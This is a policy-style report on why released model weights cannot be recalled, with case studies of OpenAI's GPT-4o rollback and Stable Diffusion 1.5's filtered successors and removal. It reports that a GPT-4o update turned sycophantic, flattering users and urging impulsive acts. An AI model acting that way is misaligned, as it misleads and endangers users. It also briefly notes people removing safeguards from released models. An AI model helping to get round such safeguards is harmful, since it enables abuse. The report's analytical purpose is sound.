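# Why released AI model weights cannot be recalled, and how long superseded versions stay in use

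## What it means to release weights, and what a recall would require

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and image generators consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. The weights are set during training and hold what the model has learned. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model only over the internet. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which ran in ChatGPT, was a hosted model of this kind. Other developers release open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machine.

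*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model but cannot close one that is already open. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models, so the point does not come only from critics of open release. It matters most when a developer discovers a fault in a published model, or builds a version with better safeguards, and wants to withdraw the old one. Whether people stop using the old version is a separate question from whether the developer can take it back. The leading case is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that has had filtered successors and was removed from its original page.

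### Weights as files

A model's weights are stored in a file, or a few files, of modest size. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight language models that the company released in August 2025. The larger has 116.8 billion weights. OpenAI stored most of them at 4.25 bits each, so the model takes up 60.8 GiB (about 65 billion bytes) and runs on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller takes up 12.8 GiB, would fit on a cheap USB stick, and runs on systems with as little as 16 GB of memory. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours of processor time, but copying it takes one download and produces a copy as good as the original.

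Developers save the weights repeatedly as they work, and each saved version is a checkpoint. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company produces a new checkpoint. It takes a base model, which has already learned from a large body of data, and trains it further on examples of good answers. Then it has the model write its own answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o this way in the model's first year. A checkpoint's successor is a later release that the developer offers in its place.

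Outsiders who hold the weights can also train the model further, merge it with another, compress it to run on weaker hardware, or add an extension. The resulting derivative either contains the original weights in altered form or needs the original file alongside it. An old checkpoint can therefore stay in use under names its developer has never heard of.

Most of this traffic passes through hubs, which are websites that host models for download. Hugging Face, the best known, hosts more than 2 million models; Civitai is another. Hugging Face keeps each model in a version-controlled folder, which preserves earlier versions of the files. A mirror is a copy uploaded by someone other than the original publisher.

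Hugging Face's guide *Download files from the Hub* describes how a download works. The user runs a short command with the model's name, and the program saves the files to the user's disk and returns their location so that other software can load the model. The command fetches the latest version unless the user gives the identifier of an older one. If the publisher makes a safety fix by replacing the files on the same page, anyone who then downloads the latest version gets the new files, but copies already on disk stay the same unless their owners run the download again. If the publisher releases the fix as a new model under a new name, running the old command again will not fetch it.

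Once a user has downloaded the weights, the developer has no part in what happens to them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the benefits of running a model locally, since the user keeps access to the same version without depending on anyone else. The provider of a hosted model can change the version without notice. Researchers who want to repeat an experiment on the same model therefore have good reason to prefer a local copy, which the developer cannot withdraw.

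*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three places where people run open-weight models: their own computers, rented general-purpose cloud machines, and companies such as Together that specialise in serving models to customers. By default, the developer sees none of this use. But a company that serves models knows which ones it is running, and could agree with the developer to monitor or restrict them. Such agreements could give real control over the largest models, because few people can afford the hardware to run them. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the processors needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost $200,000 or more. People can run a small model on a laptop without going through such a company.

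### A withdrawal that worked: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April it began a full return to the previous version, which it deliberately spread over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. By 2 May it had reported that GPT-4o traffic was going to the earlier version.

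ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. These users did not have to install anything and could not decline the change.

Three conditions made this possible. People reached the model through a service OpenAI ran, so OpenAI could make the change in one place. OpenAI also controlled which checkpoint answered their messages. And it had never published the weights, so users had no copy of the faulty version to keep running. A hosted model's weights can still get out through theft or a leak, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025.

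*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the GPT-4o episode with OpenAI's open-weight release of gpt-oss-120b. Users were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no equivalent way to reverse the release. The model card OpenAI published with the release warns that determined attackers could retrain the models to get around their safety training, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add further protections or "to revoke access".

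A developer that releases weights loses more than the ability to withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the operator of a hosted model can do after launch: monitor usage, limit how much each user can request, detect and investigate abuse, cut off individual users, update safeguards, and discontinue the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer can no longer do any of these things for that copy. The developer may also offer the same model through its own service, where it keeps all of these controls.

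### What a recall would need

The European Union's AI Act, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, distinguishes a withdrawal from a recall. A withdrawal is any measure meant to stop an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. A recall is meant to get systems that deployers already have returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled. Removing a model's page from a hub, known as a takedown, resembles a withdrawal because it stops supply from that page but leaves every earlier download in place. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Read literally, a recall would therefore not cover a hobbyist with the weights on a home computer.

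To recall gpt-oss-120b in this fuller sense, OpenAI would first have to find every copy. Hugging Face publishes a download count for each model, but this gives the developer only a total, not a list of holders. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the count is based on requests to the hub's servers, with no information sent from the user. A developer can require people to register before they download, but the register covers only the first recipients. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA 1 release of March 2023 as evidence that limits on who may have a model are hard to enforce. People can also share weights over peer-to-peer networks, where no hub records the transfer. OpenAI would also have to recognise each derivative as a descendant of its own model.

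After finding the copies, the company would have to contact the people who hold them. It could write to the companies that serve the model commercially, but it has no way to contact someone who downloaded the file a year ago and runs it offline.

A recall would also require the developer to make everyone who has a copy delete it. The developer can't remotely disable an ordinary weights file, so it can only ask people to delete their copies or rely on whatever legal force a licence or court has. It then has no way to check that they did. If one copy survives on a backup drive, people can make any number of new copies from it.

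Tse and colleagues describe technical measures that could fill some of these gaps. Fingerprints and watermarks in the weights would help trace a derivative back to its source, although people with some skill can defeat them. Encrypted weights would run only after an authorised decryption step. This comes closest to a true recall mechanism, because whoever holds the keys could stop issuing them. But nobody has yet shown that it works on a frontier model, and it would not affect weights that developers have already published in usable form.

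Bengio and colleagues write that releases of open-weight models "are irreversible" and that nobody can roll back all existing copies. They judge that removing a model from hubs still puts a significant barrier in front of many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. They add that the operator of a hosted model can push a fix to everyone at once, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. Other developers who have built the old model into their products inherit its flaws.

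Several works say that releasing weights is irreversible, but they are less independent than they look, because Casper, Kapoor and Bommasani all belonged to the group that wrote the *International AI Safety Report*. This overlap matters little, since the claim follows from how files and networks behave, and people who disagree about the dangers of open release accept it. Kapoor and colleagues found too little evidence to settle how much open models add to most kinds of misuse, yet they are as firm about irreversibility as OpenAI.

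### Existence, fetching and use

Because a developer cannot recall a released model, copies may continue to exist, but this does not show how many people still want one. Discussions of old models often conflate three quantities that can change independently.

Once a popular model's weights are released, copies will almost certainly exist indefinitely.

Another measure of use is how many new copies people download in a given month. Hubs measure something close to this, but Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so its total includes an automated system's nightly requests for the same file and leaves out a person's daily use of a saved copy.

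A model's harms and benefits depend on how much people use it, which is also the hardest thing to observe. Casper and colleagues list the difficulty of tracking the spread and use of open-weight models among the basic obstacles to managing their risks. Investigators have to infer use from traces such as derivatives, images, or discussions among the people who make them.

A takedown can immediately end downloads from one page without reducing use, because everyone who wanted the model already has it. Use can also collapse while thousands of copies remain on disks, because a better model has come out. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish a model's availability from people's practical access to it, which depends on hardware, software, documentation and skill. An old checkpoint that no current program will load is available but useless to most people, while almost anyone can use one that a popular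 program installs with a click. So a developer who can no longer recall a model may still be able to make it more obscure, and Casper and colleagues grant that ending distribution can make a model much less accessible even though existing copies remain.

Displacement means a fall in actual use of an earlier checkpoint, and there are four main ways to bring it about. A developer can release a safer successor, which works only to the extent that users choose to switch. The publisher or the hub can take the old model down, which prevents new downloads from that source but reduces use only among people who had not yet saved a copy or who rely on the hub each time they run it. A licence can forbid certain uses or require users to move to a newer version, but it works only if users comply or someone enforces it. A court or regulator can order a company to stop distributing or running the model,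 but such an order is far easier to enforce against hubs and commercial hosts than against an unknown person with a 13-gigabyte copy of the model.

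## Reasons to expect old versions to stay in use, and reasons to expect them to fade

One can reasonably argue that people will keep using a superseded model for years, or that they will abandon it within months. The arguments differ mainly in their assumptions about who still wants the old version and what for.

### How likely a copy is to survive

Suppose n people or servers each hold a copy of a model, and a removal campaign eliminates each copy with probability p. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of eliminating every copy is pⁿ, so the chance that at least one survives is 1 − pⁿ.

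If a campaign to eliminate a model has a 95% chance of deleting each of 100 copies, independently of the others, the chance that it deletes all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The chance that at least one copy survives is therefore about 99.4%.

| Chance of removing each copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% survival | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
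| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To have an even chance of eliminating all 100 copies, the campaign would need about a 99.3% chance of removing each one. For 10,000 copies, it would need about a 99.993% chance.

The formula overstates survival when one decision removes many copies at once. If all 100 copies are on three hubs, and each hub deletes all of its copies or none, the campaign has to succeed three times instead of 100. The chance of survival drops to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Many private owners may also delete a model around the same time for the same reason, such as the release of a better one.

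Other departures from the formula make survival more likely. Some copies are much harder to remove than others, and one offline copy with a 10% chance of removal gives the model at least a 90% chance of surviving, whatever happens to the rest. News of a takedown may prompt people to save or upload the model, which raises n during the campaign. The formula also covers only one round of removal, and anyone with a surviving copy can distribute the model again.

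Weights can spread without a public release. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) cites a Mistral model with 70 billion weights that one of the company's early customers leaked.

Even if copies survive, how much people use the old version depends on what they gain by leaving it.

### How users choose between versions

In a simple model, a user moves to the successor when G > R + C. G is the gain in quality, R is the value of whatever the developer removed, such as the ability to draw nudity, and C is the time, effort and money needed to switch. All three are measured by what they are worth to that user.

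Users can have several reasons to stay with an old version. Someone who makes images may have collected dozens of add-ons trained for one checkpoint, and these will not work on a successor with a different internal structure. Prompts that took weeks to refine may no longer give the same results, and the successor may need a better graphics card. A scientist who has to reproduce an earlier result needs the original model, however much better the successor is.

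R can be high for people who intend no harm. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of researchers who needed models without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech.

The inequality leaves out harm to other people unless the user cares about it or fears being held liable, so a far safer successor can still give users of the old version no reason to switch. A company that has built a product on the old version bears the cost of switching, while much of the benefit may go to its customers or to strangers. Tse and colleagues warn that such a company may well decline a fix. Users also have to know about the change, and Eiras and colleagues note that not all well-intentioned users keep up with new licence terms.

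There is little evidence on the size of switching costs. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues judge that these costs are probably low for most malicious users. They expect exceptions when the new model needs more computing power or is harder to integrate, and especially when someone moves from a closed model to an open one. They did not measure the costs, and they were considering moves between rival companies' models. Moving to the same developer's successor might be easier if add-ons and prompts carry over.

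How hard it is to switch also depends on what other users do. People write add-ons and tutorials for the version that others use, so each user has a reason to wait until the others switch. Even newcomers, who have no work tied to the old version, may choose it because more material exists for it.

A hypothetical example shows why the total number of users can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 people use an old version, and its successor lacks one of its functions. For each user, the successor's improvements are worth 5 points and the effort of switching takes away 2. The missing function is worth nothing to 900 of them, so they gain 3 points by switching and do so. The other 100 value it at 10 points, so they would be 7 points worse off if they switched, and they stay. Use of the old version falls by 90%.

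Now suppose 20 of the original 1,000 users were misusing the model, and all 20 needed the removed function. They are among the 100 who stayed, so misuse has not fallen, and misusers' share of the old version's users has risen from 2% to 20%. The other 80 may be artists or researchers with legitimate reasons to stay.

The result depends on misusers wanting what the developer removed. People who use a model to write spam may find that the successor does it better and switch to it along with everyone else. That reduces misuse of the old version without reducing the amount of spam.

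Real users can also keep more than one version. The old file takes up only disk space, so a person can use the successor for most work and go back to the old version for whatever the successor refuses. Williams and colleagues warn that a malicious user may be able to do more harm with two models together than with either alone.

A takedown also adds the effort of finding a copy, but only for people who do not already have one. In the example, a newcomer who wants the removed function prefers the old version by 5 points. If the effort of searching outweighs that preference, the newcomer settles for the successor or gives up. The 100 people with saved copies are unaffected. This fits the view of Bengio and colleagues that removal from hubs hinders casual misusers much more than motivated ones.

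### Whether better models make old ones obsolete

Eiras and colleagues, who favour open release, list 14 near-term effects of open models and count only two as drawbacks. One is that nobody can roll back an open model or force its users to update. They suggest that this drawback will shrink over time, because attackers should find older models less attractive as better ones appear, especially closed ones. The newer models also come with better monitoring, so attackers who switch to them would be easier to catch.

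A newer model will draw misusers away from an old one only if it is more useful for their own task. Suppose an old model does a harmful job tolerably and never refuses, while its hosted successor does the job three times as well but completes only one such request in ten. If the old model yields 1 unit of useful work per request, the successor yields 0.3 on average. The successor would have to comply more than a third of the time to be worth switching to, even before counting the risk of getting caught. Its safeguards therefore give the misuser a reason to stay with the old model.

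The argument that old versions will fade is much stronger for tasks the old model cannot do at all, because an attacker gains nothing from a permissive model that is too weak to help. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in using open models to find software vulnerabilities automatically. Defenders also keep fixing their software, so an old attack tool may lose value even if the file never changes.

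Kapoor and colleagues assume that people will keep using already released models to make sexual images of real people without their consent, even if future models have robust safeguards. Many image generators could already run on an iPhone or a MacBook when they wrote. If the pictures are already convincing enough to hurt someone, a newer model that makes sharper ones adds little for the person making them, and victims can't protect themselves with anything like a software patch. By contrast, Eiras and colleagues suggest that old models in general "might" lose their appeal to attackers over time.

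Attackers who do want more capability may not need a monitored service. Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight models only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. An attacker willing to wait that long can download a comparable model and run it privately. The old checkpoint still falls out of use, but the attacker avoids the monitoring that Eiras and colleagues count on.

People may also be able to alter the successor. In the opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have appeared since its release. Tse and colleagues describe how a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run.

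If someone altered the successor to restore the removed function, the 100 remaining users in the invented example would get the better quality without losing the function. They would all switch, and use of the old version would fall to zero. The 20 misusers would continue with a better tool. How easily the function can be restored depends on how the developer removed it, and experiments have tested how well training-data filtering withstands further training. If restoring the function is difficult, the old version remains the easiest way to get it.

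### How surviving versions change the risk of new releases

Old models also affect how developers judge new ones. A release's marginal risk is the harm it adds to what existing tools allow. To assess it, Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to specify the threat, the risk that exists without open models, and the existing defences. Analysts then look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily society could defend against it, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out part of this analysis.

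A new model's marginal risk depends heavily on which existing technology it is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that some kind of misuse causes 10 units of harm a year without AI and 30 with an old open-weight model in circulation, and that a new release raises the total to 33. The new release's marginal risk is 23 units on the first baseline and 3 on the second. If the developer could recall the old model, the second figure would be much higher, because the new release would then enable most of the misuse that the old one enables now.

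According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological know-how and troubleshooting, and existing open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. Özcan and colleagues say that OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than other existing models, and they object that this standard is "a moving target".

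Comparing a new model with those already available makes sense because withholding it prevents little harm if everyone can already get the same capability cheaply. But this baseline can keep rising. Five releases that each raise it by 3 units raise it by 15 in total, though each increase looks minor by itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. A provider can lower the baseline by withdrawing a hosted model, but surviving open-weight models remain part of it. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging new open-weight releases by comparison with earlier ones.

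Companies have not settled on one baseline for comparing risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) found it unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems, and if so, whether a company should count its own or only its competitors'. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Microsoft's framework explicitly counted open-weight models already available.

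An old model belongs in the baseline only to the extent that misusers would use it. Williams and colleagues point out that bad actors may not know which model would help them most, or may find it hard to switch to. An old checkpoint on an obscure mirror is a poor substitute for a well-known new release that anyone can run. So unless other permissive models have replaced the old one, a developer can't consistently claim both that it is obsolete and that its continued availability makes an equally permissive new model harmless.

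Accidents should be considered separately, because the harm from a flaw such as dangerous health advice grows with the number of people exposed. If an old model with that flaw has 100 users left and a new release with the same flaw attracts a million, the new release adds a great deal of harm even though it has no new capabilities.

### What each argument predicts

| Argument | Downloads of the old version | Misuse | Effect of a takedown |
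|---|---|---|---|
| Some copies survive | Stop at the original page after removal, but remain possible elsewhere | No prediction | Mirrors appear or persist |
| Users weigh gains against losses | Fall as successors improve, more slowly where there are many add-ons | Falls less than total use if misusers want the removed function | Deters some newcomers but few people with saved copies |
| Better models make old ones obsolete | Fall | Misuse of the old version falls too | Adds little, since use is already fading |
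| People alter the successor | Fall, perhaps almost to zero | Continues with altered successors | Does little to reduce misuse |
| Surviving models lower marginal risk | No prediction | Each release appears to add little while the total rises | Raises the next release's measured risk if it really cuts access |

A fall in downloads is consistent with three of these arguments, so it cannot show which is right. Data on which checkpoints misusers run would help more. If old models become obsolete for everyone, an old version's share of misuse should fall about as fast as its share of ordinary use. If misusers keep using the old version for a function that was removed from later ones, its share of misuse should fall more slowly. If they have switched to modified versions of the newer model, investigators should find those versions in recent cases.

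If a model's downloads were falling as fast before the hub removed its page as after, the takedown may have changed very little. A sudden drop at the original page could mean that people gave up or that they went to a mirror, so the count has to include downloads from mirrors.

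## Stable Diffusion 1.5: release, filtered successors and removal

A filtered successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out about a month after version 1.5 was released. Version 1.5's original page was taken down almost two years later, so the effects of the successor and the takedown can be examined separately.

### A disputed release in October 2022

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* credits the original Stable Diffusion to a team from a research group at LMU Munich, led by Robin Rombach of Stability AI and Patrick Esser of Runway. Stability AI paid for the computing power and released the first version with open weights in August 2022, along with a licence, a user agreement and a classifier that blocked explicit images. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, judge that none of these was a substantial barrier to misuse. The classifier was separate from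 the weights, so anyone running the model on their own computer could switch it off by editing the code. The weights had been trained on loosely curated web images, many of them explicit.

Runway published version 1.5 on its own Hugging Face page in October 2022, and the page's change log has entries from 20 October. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread on the model's page, julien-c wrote for Hugging Face that Stability had asked for a takedown and called the model a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face did not know what the two companies had agreed. It flagged the page as disputed and left the files up while it waited for a formal legal request. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability for donating the computing power. Stability's lawyers then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the thread.

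The request was about ownership, but some users suspected that Stability had been holding 1.5 back until it could restrict explicit images. One of them predicted that restrictions in future versions would lead to "fewer people deciding to upgrade", since version 1.4 was already in circulation. Stability introduced such restrictions about a month later.

Other users were copying the model. One posted that they were typing the command to copy the whole page while they read the argument. Another had already adapted a demonstration program so that people could run 1.5 on Google's servers. Even a successful takedown that week would have come too late to keep the model from spreading.

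The dispute also left responsibility divided between the two companies. Stability released the safer successors, but Runway controlled the download page for 1.5. When critics later asked Stability about 1.5, the company said it had neither released nor maintained that version.

### The filter in versions 2.0 and 2.1

Stability released version 2.0 in late November 2022. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, found that its images were larger and noticeably better, and that Stability's other choices were controversial. The most disputed choice was a filter on the training data.

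Stability trained 2.0 from scratch on part of LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion web images and their captions. LAION, the nonprofit that compiled the index, also made a classifier that scores each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. Developers choose a threshold and keep only the images that score below it. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* records a threshold of 0.1 for version 2.0, which is very strict because it keeps only images rated less than 10% likely to be unsafe.

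If the scores were accurate probabilities, one in ten images that scored exactly 0.1 would be explicit, so at that score the filter would discard nine harmless images for every explicit one. Many of the harmless images near the threshold would presumably show people, since such a classifier would tend to give landscapes lower scores.

Stability AI described the same problem two weeks later in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). The company credited a more diverse dataset with better pictures of architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but wrote that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Users had to work harder to get good pictures of people, including fully clothed ones. Stability said it had responded to these complaints by making the filter less aggressive for version 2.1, though it still removed adult content.

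A copy of the 2.1 model card on Hugging Face lists the new threshold as 0.98, so the filter now discarded only images that the classifier was almost certain were explicit. Images that scored 0.5 or even 0.9 would have been excluded from the data for 2.0 but included in the data for 2.1. If the scores were accurate, nine in ten images that scored 0.9 would be explicit.

Stability made 2.1, however, by training the finished 2.0 model further. The basic 2.0 model had gone through 1.4 million training steps on strictly filtered data, and Stability added 220,000 steps at the looser setting to make the basic version of 2.1, so about 86% of that model's training used the strict filter. The change of setting is easy to miss because Microsoft Azure's catalogue entry for 2.1 still gives the threshold as "0.1 (conservative)" in its summary of the training data.

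Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, explained the filtering on the chat service Discord by writing, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. "NSFW", short for "not safe for work", means sexually explicit or otherwise unsuitable for viewing in public. An image generator can combine things that appear only separately in its training data, so a model trained on images of children and images of sexual activity may be able to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) even if its training data contained none. Developers could avoid that combination by removing either kind of image, and Stability chose to remove the explicit ones.

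Mostaque also told critics that they could train explicit content back into the model themselves. In the same discussion he argued that it is hard to remove something a model has learned and much easier to add something new, and compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base that users could top as they liked. So Stability never presented the filter as permanent, though someone had to do extra training before 2.0 could make the images that 1.5 made immediately.

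### A second change in version 2.0

Stability changed both the filter and the text encoder between versions 1.5 and 2.0, so users' reaction to 2.0 is not good evidence of how they respond to a safer successor.

The text encoder converts the prompt into numbers that guide image generation. It therefore largely determines what the model associates with a name or a style. The 1.x versions used OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data OpenAI had never disclosed. Version 2.0 used OpenCLIP, which LAION had built with Stability's support. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* called the switch the most relevant change in the release.

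Users noticed the change at once. Many had been adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist, to their prompts because it reliably improved the result. Willison (2022), in *29th November 2022*, reported that this and many other old tricks no longer worked. Some users accused Stability of deleting artists from the training data. Mostaque denied it and attributed the difference to the encoder, because OpenAI's data had contained many celebrities and artists and LAION's did not. Users who wanted to restore them would have to train the model further.

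The filter used for 2.0 removed explicit images and, by accident, many ordinary pictures of people. The new encoder weakened artists' styles and celebrities' likenesses. Users also had to relearn how to write prompts, although Willison found that negative prompts, which list what the picture should leave out, worked extremely well in the new version.

Kamachee and colleagues collected complaints about Stable Diffusion 2.0 from Reddit. One user wrote that people had abandoned it because it could not generate explicit content. Another called it "pretty poor for celebrities, artists, and NSFW content", a list that includes effects of both the encoder and the filter.

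Version 2.1 comes closest to separating the effects of the filter from those of the new encoder, because Stability loosened the filter but kept the encoder. If the main problem had been the strict filter's damage to ordinary pictures, 2.1 should have won many people back, but it doesn't seem to have. The other possible explanations are the encoder, the remaining limits on explicit images, and the head start of 1.5, for which people had already written add-ons and guides. Researchers who compare the versions also have trouble separating the effects of encoder and data. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) tested all the official versions for inappropriate output and noted that 2.0 and 2.1 differ from the earlier ones in both.

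### Whether SDXL drew users away

Stability's next major model, SDXL, came out in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues believe that Stability went back to training on explicit images after the reaction to 2.0. They infer this from how people used SDXL, since its technical report did not discuss explicit content in the training data. Stability has said that its later models have robust safeguards against CSAM, including filtered training data. Both accounts can be true, because a company can filter out child abuse images and still train on legal adult ones.

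To compare the three generations, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for images using three explicit terms and counted the uploaded derivatives. They also reported the ratio of explicit to other derivatives, which is the basis for the last row of the table.

| On Civitai | 1.x versions | 2.x versions | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image results for three explicit search terms | More than 179,000 | 128 | More than 300,000 |
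| Derivatives tagged as explicit | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Other derivatives (calculated) | About 76,000 | About 930 | About 28,000 |

Kamachee and colleagues interpret these figures as showing a strong association between filtering and reduced explicit use, and add that changes in architecture or users' preferences may have contributed. The last row suggests that other causes mattered a great deal. The 2.x versions have about 200 times fewer explicit derivatives than the 1.x versions, but they also have about 80 times fewer derivatives of every other kind. If only people who wanted explicit images had avoided 2.x, the number of other derivatives should have fallen much less.

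The filter could still explain much of that. Many artists draw people, nude or clothed, and users who don't may still choose the version with the most add-ons. If the filter drove away the people who made add-ons, it gave these users a reason to leave too. The counts can't separate this effect from that of the encoder.

SDXL doesn't settle the question either. It brought back OpenAI's encoder alongside a newer version of OpenCLIP, and it was larger and made better images. It may have succeeded because of the explicit training data that Kamachee and colleagues suspect it had, the familiar encoder, the better images, or all three.

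SDXL attracted a great deal of work, and its explicit image results exceed those of the 1.x versions. But these are running totals, which count a long-unused derivative from 2022 the same as one from last week. They show that people took up SDXL, but not that they gave up 1.5. In August 2024, 13 months after SDXL's release, 1.5 was still the most downloaded image generator on Hugging Face. Stability's later Stable Diffusion 3 moved further from 1.5 by replacing the central network with a transformer, so add-ons made for the old network would not fit it.

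### The Stanford study of December 2023

Concern about 1.5 grew sharply when David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, published a study of its training data, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), on 20 December 2023. Thiel wanted to measure how much actual abuse images might have contributed to training models on LAION-5B. He told Tech Policy Press that the work began in about September.

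Looking through billions of pictures for abuse material would have been illegal and impractical, so the researchers used four automated methods. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, computes a fingerprint that stays much the same when an image is resized or slightly altered, and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Cryptographic hashes match only exact copies of a file. The researchers then ran nearest-neighbour searches, which look for images similar to one already identified and so can find material that is not in any database of known images. They also used classifiers trained to recognise abuse material.

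Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that the researchers did not view any abuse content. They reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed the matches where it could.

The study found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside organisations validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. That is roughly one for every 1.5 million entries in the index. The researchers thought the true number was probably much higher, because LAION-5B contains links instead of pictures and by late 2023 they could check only what was still online. Forbes' *Stable Diffusion 1.5 Was Trained On Illegal Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) adds that they had examined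 only a small part of the dataset. LAION took the dataset offline the same week.

Thiel judged that these images, a few thousand among billions, probably had some influence on the model's output, but did not conclude that they had drastically changed it beyond the model's existing ability to combine sexual activity with children. Thiel considered repeated copies of the same picture a particular problem because they could reinforce the likeness of a specific victim. In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), the child-safety nonprofit Thorn attributes the unusually high risk of 1.5 partly to the CSAM in its training data and partly to the presence of explicit images of adults alongside innocent images of children, the combination Mostaque had wanted to break up. Thorn also found that offenders still favoured derivatives of 1.5.

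Because the risk comes from combining legal material as well as from the abuse images, an effective filter has to remove something that many law-abiding users want. If the abuse images had been the only problem, Stability could have deleted a few thousand files and retrained the model. The result would have been almost indistinguishable from 1.5, and few users would have had a reason to refuse it.

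Thiel also wrote in the report that users were dissatisfied with the later, more heavily filtered versions, and that 1.5 had therefore remained the most popular model for making explicit images. This fits the Reddit complaints and the prediction from October 2022. But Thiel measured the dataset, and none of the four methods tests why users stayed with 1.5. The filter is the obvious explanation for people who wanted explicit images. Thiel's claim does not cover the much larger number of people who built ordinary derivatives and also avoided 2.x.

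The report recommended that hosts stop distributing models built on 1.5 unless those models had proper safeguards. Thiel did not expect to eliminate every copy, and wrote that the consequences of the model's training would last "for some time to come". Fortune (2023) described the aim as making the older version disappear "from all but the darkest corners of the internet", and quoted Thiel as saying that legitimate platforms, such as Civitai, could stop offering it for download. If the main hubs cooperate, this can make the model obscure without a recall.

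### The removal of August 2024

For eight months the main hubs did not cooperate, and Runway's page stayed up. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported that Jeff Allen, a data scientist at the Integrity Institute, found more than 6 million downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in a single month. The figure counts requests from both people and programs, so the number of people who downloaded the model was smaller.

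The article was written by people who describe themselves as AI safety experts, and they had asked Hugging Face why it still hosted the model. A spokesperson, Brigitte Tousignant, did not answer directly. She said the company does not tolerate CSAM, uses a variety of safety tools and encourages people to use Safe Stable Diffusion, a version that identifies and suppresses inappropriate images. Hugging Face hosted both that version and the original, which was receiving millions of requests a month through the site.

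On 29 August 2024 the Stable Diffusion 1.5 page disappeared from Hugging Face. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model and referred questions to Runway. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway said the next day that it had planned to retire research models and code that nobody was actively maintaining.

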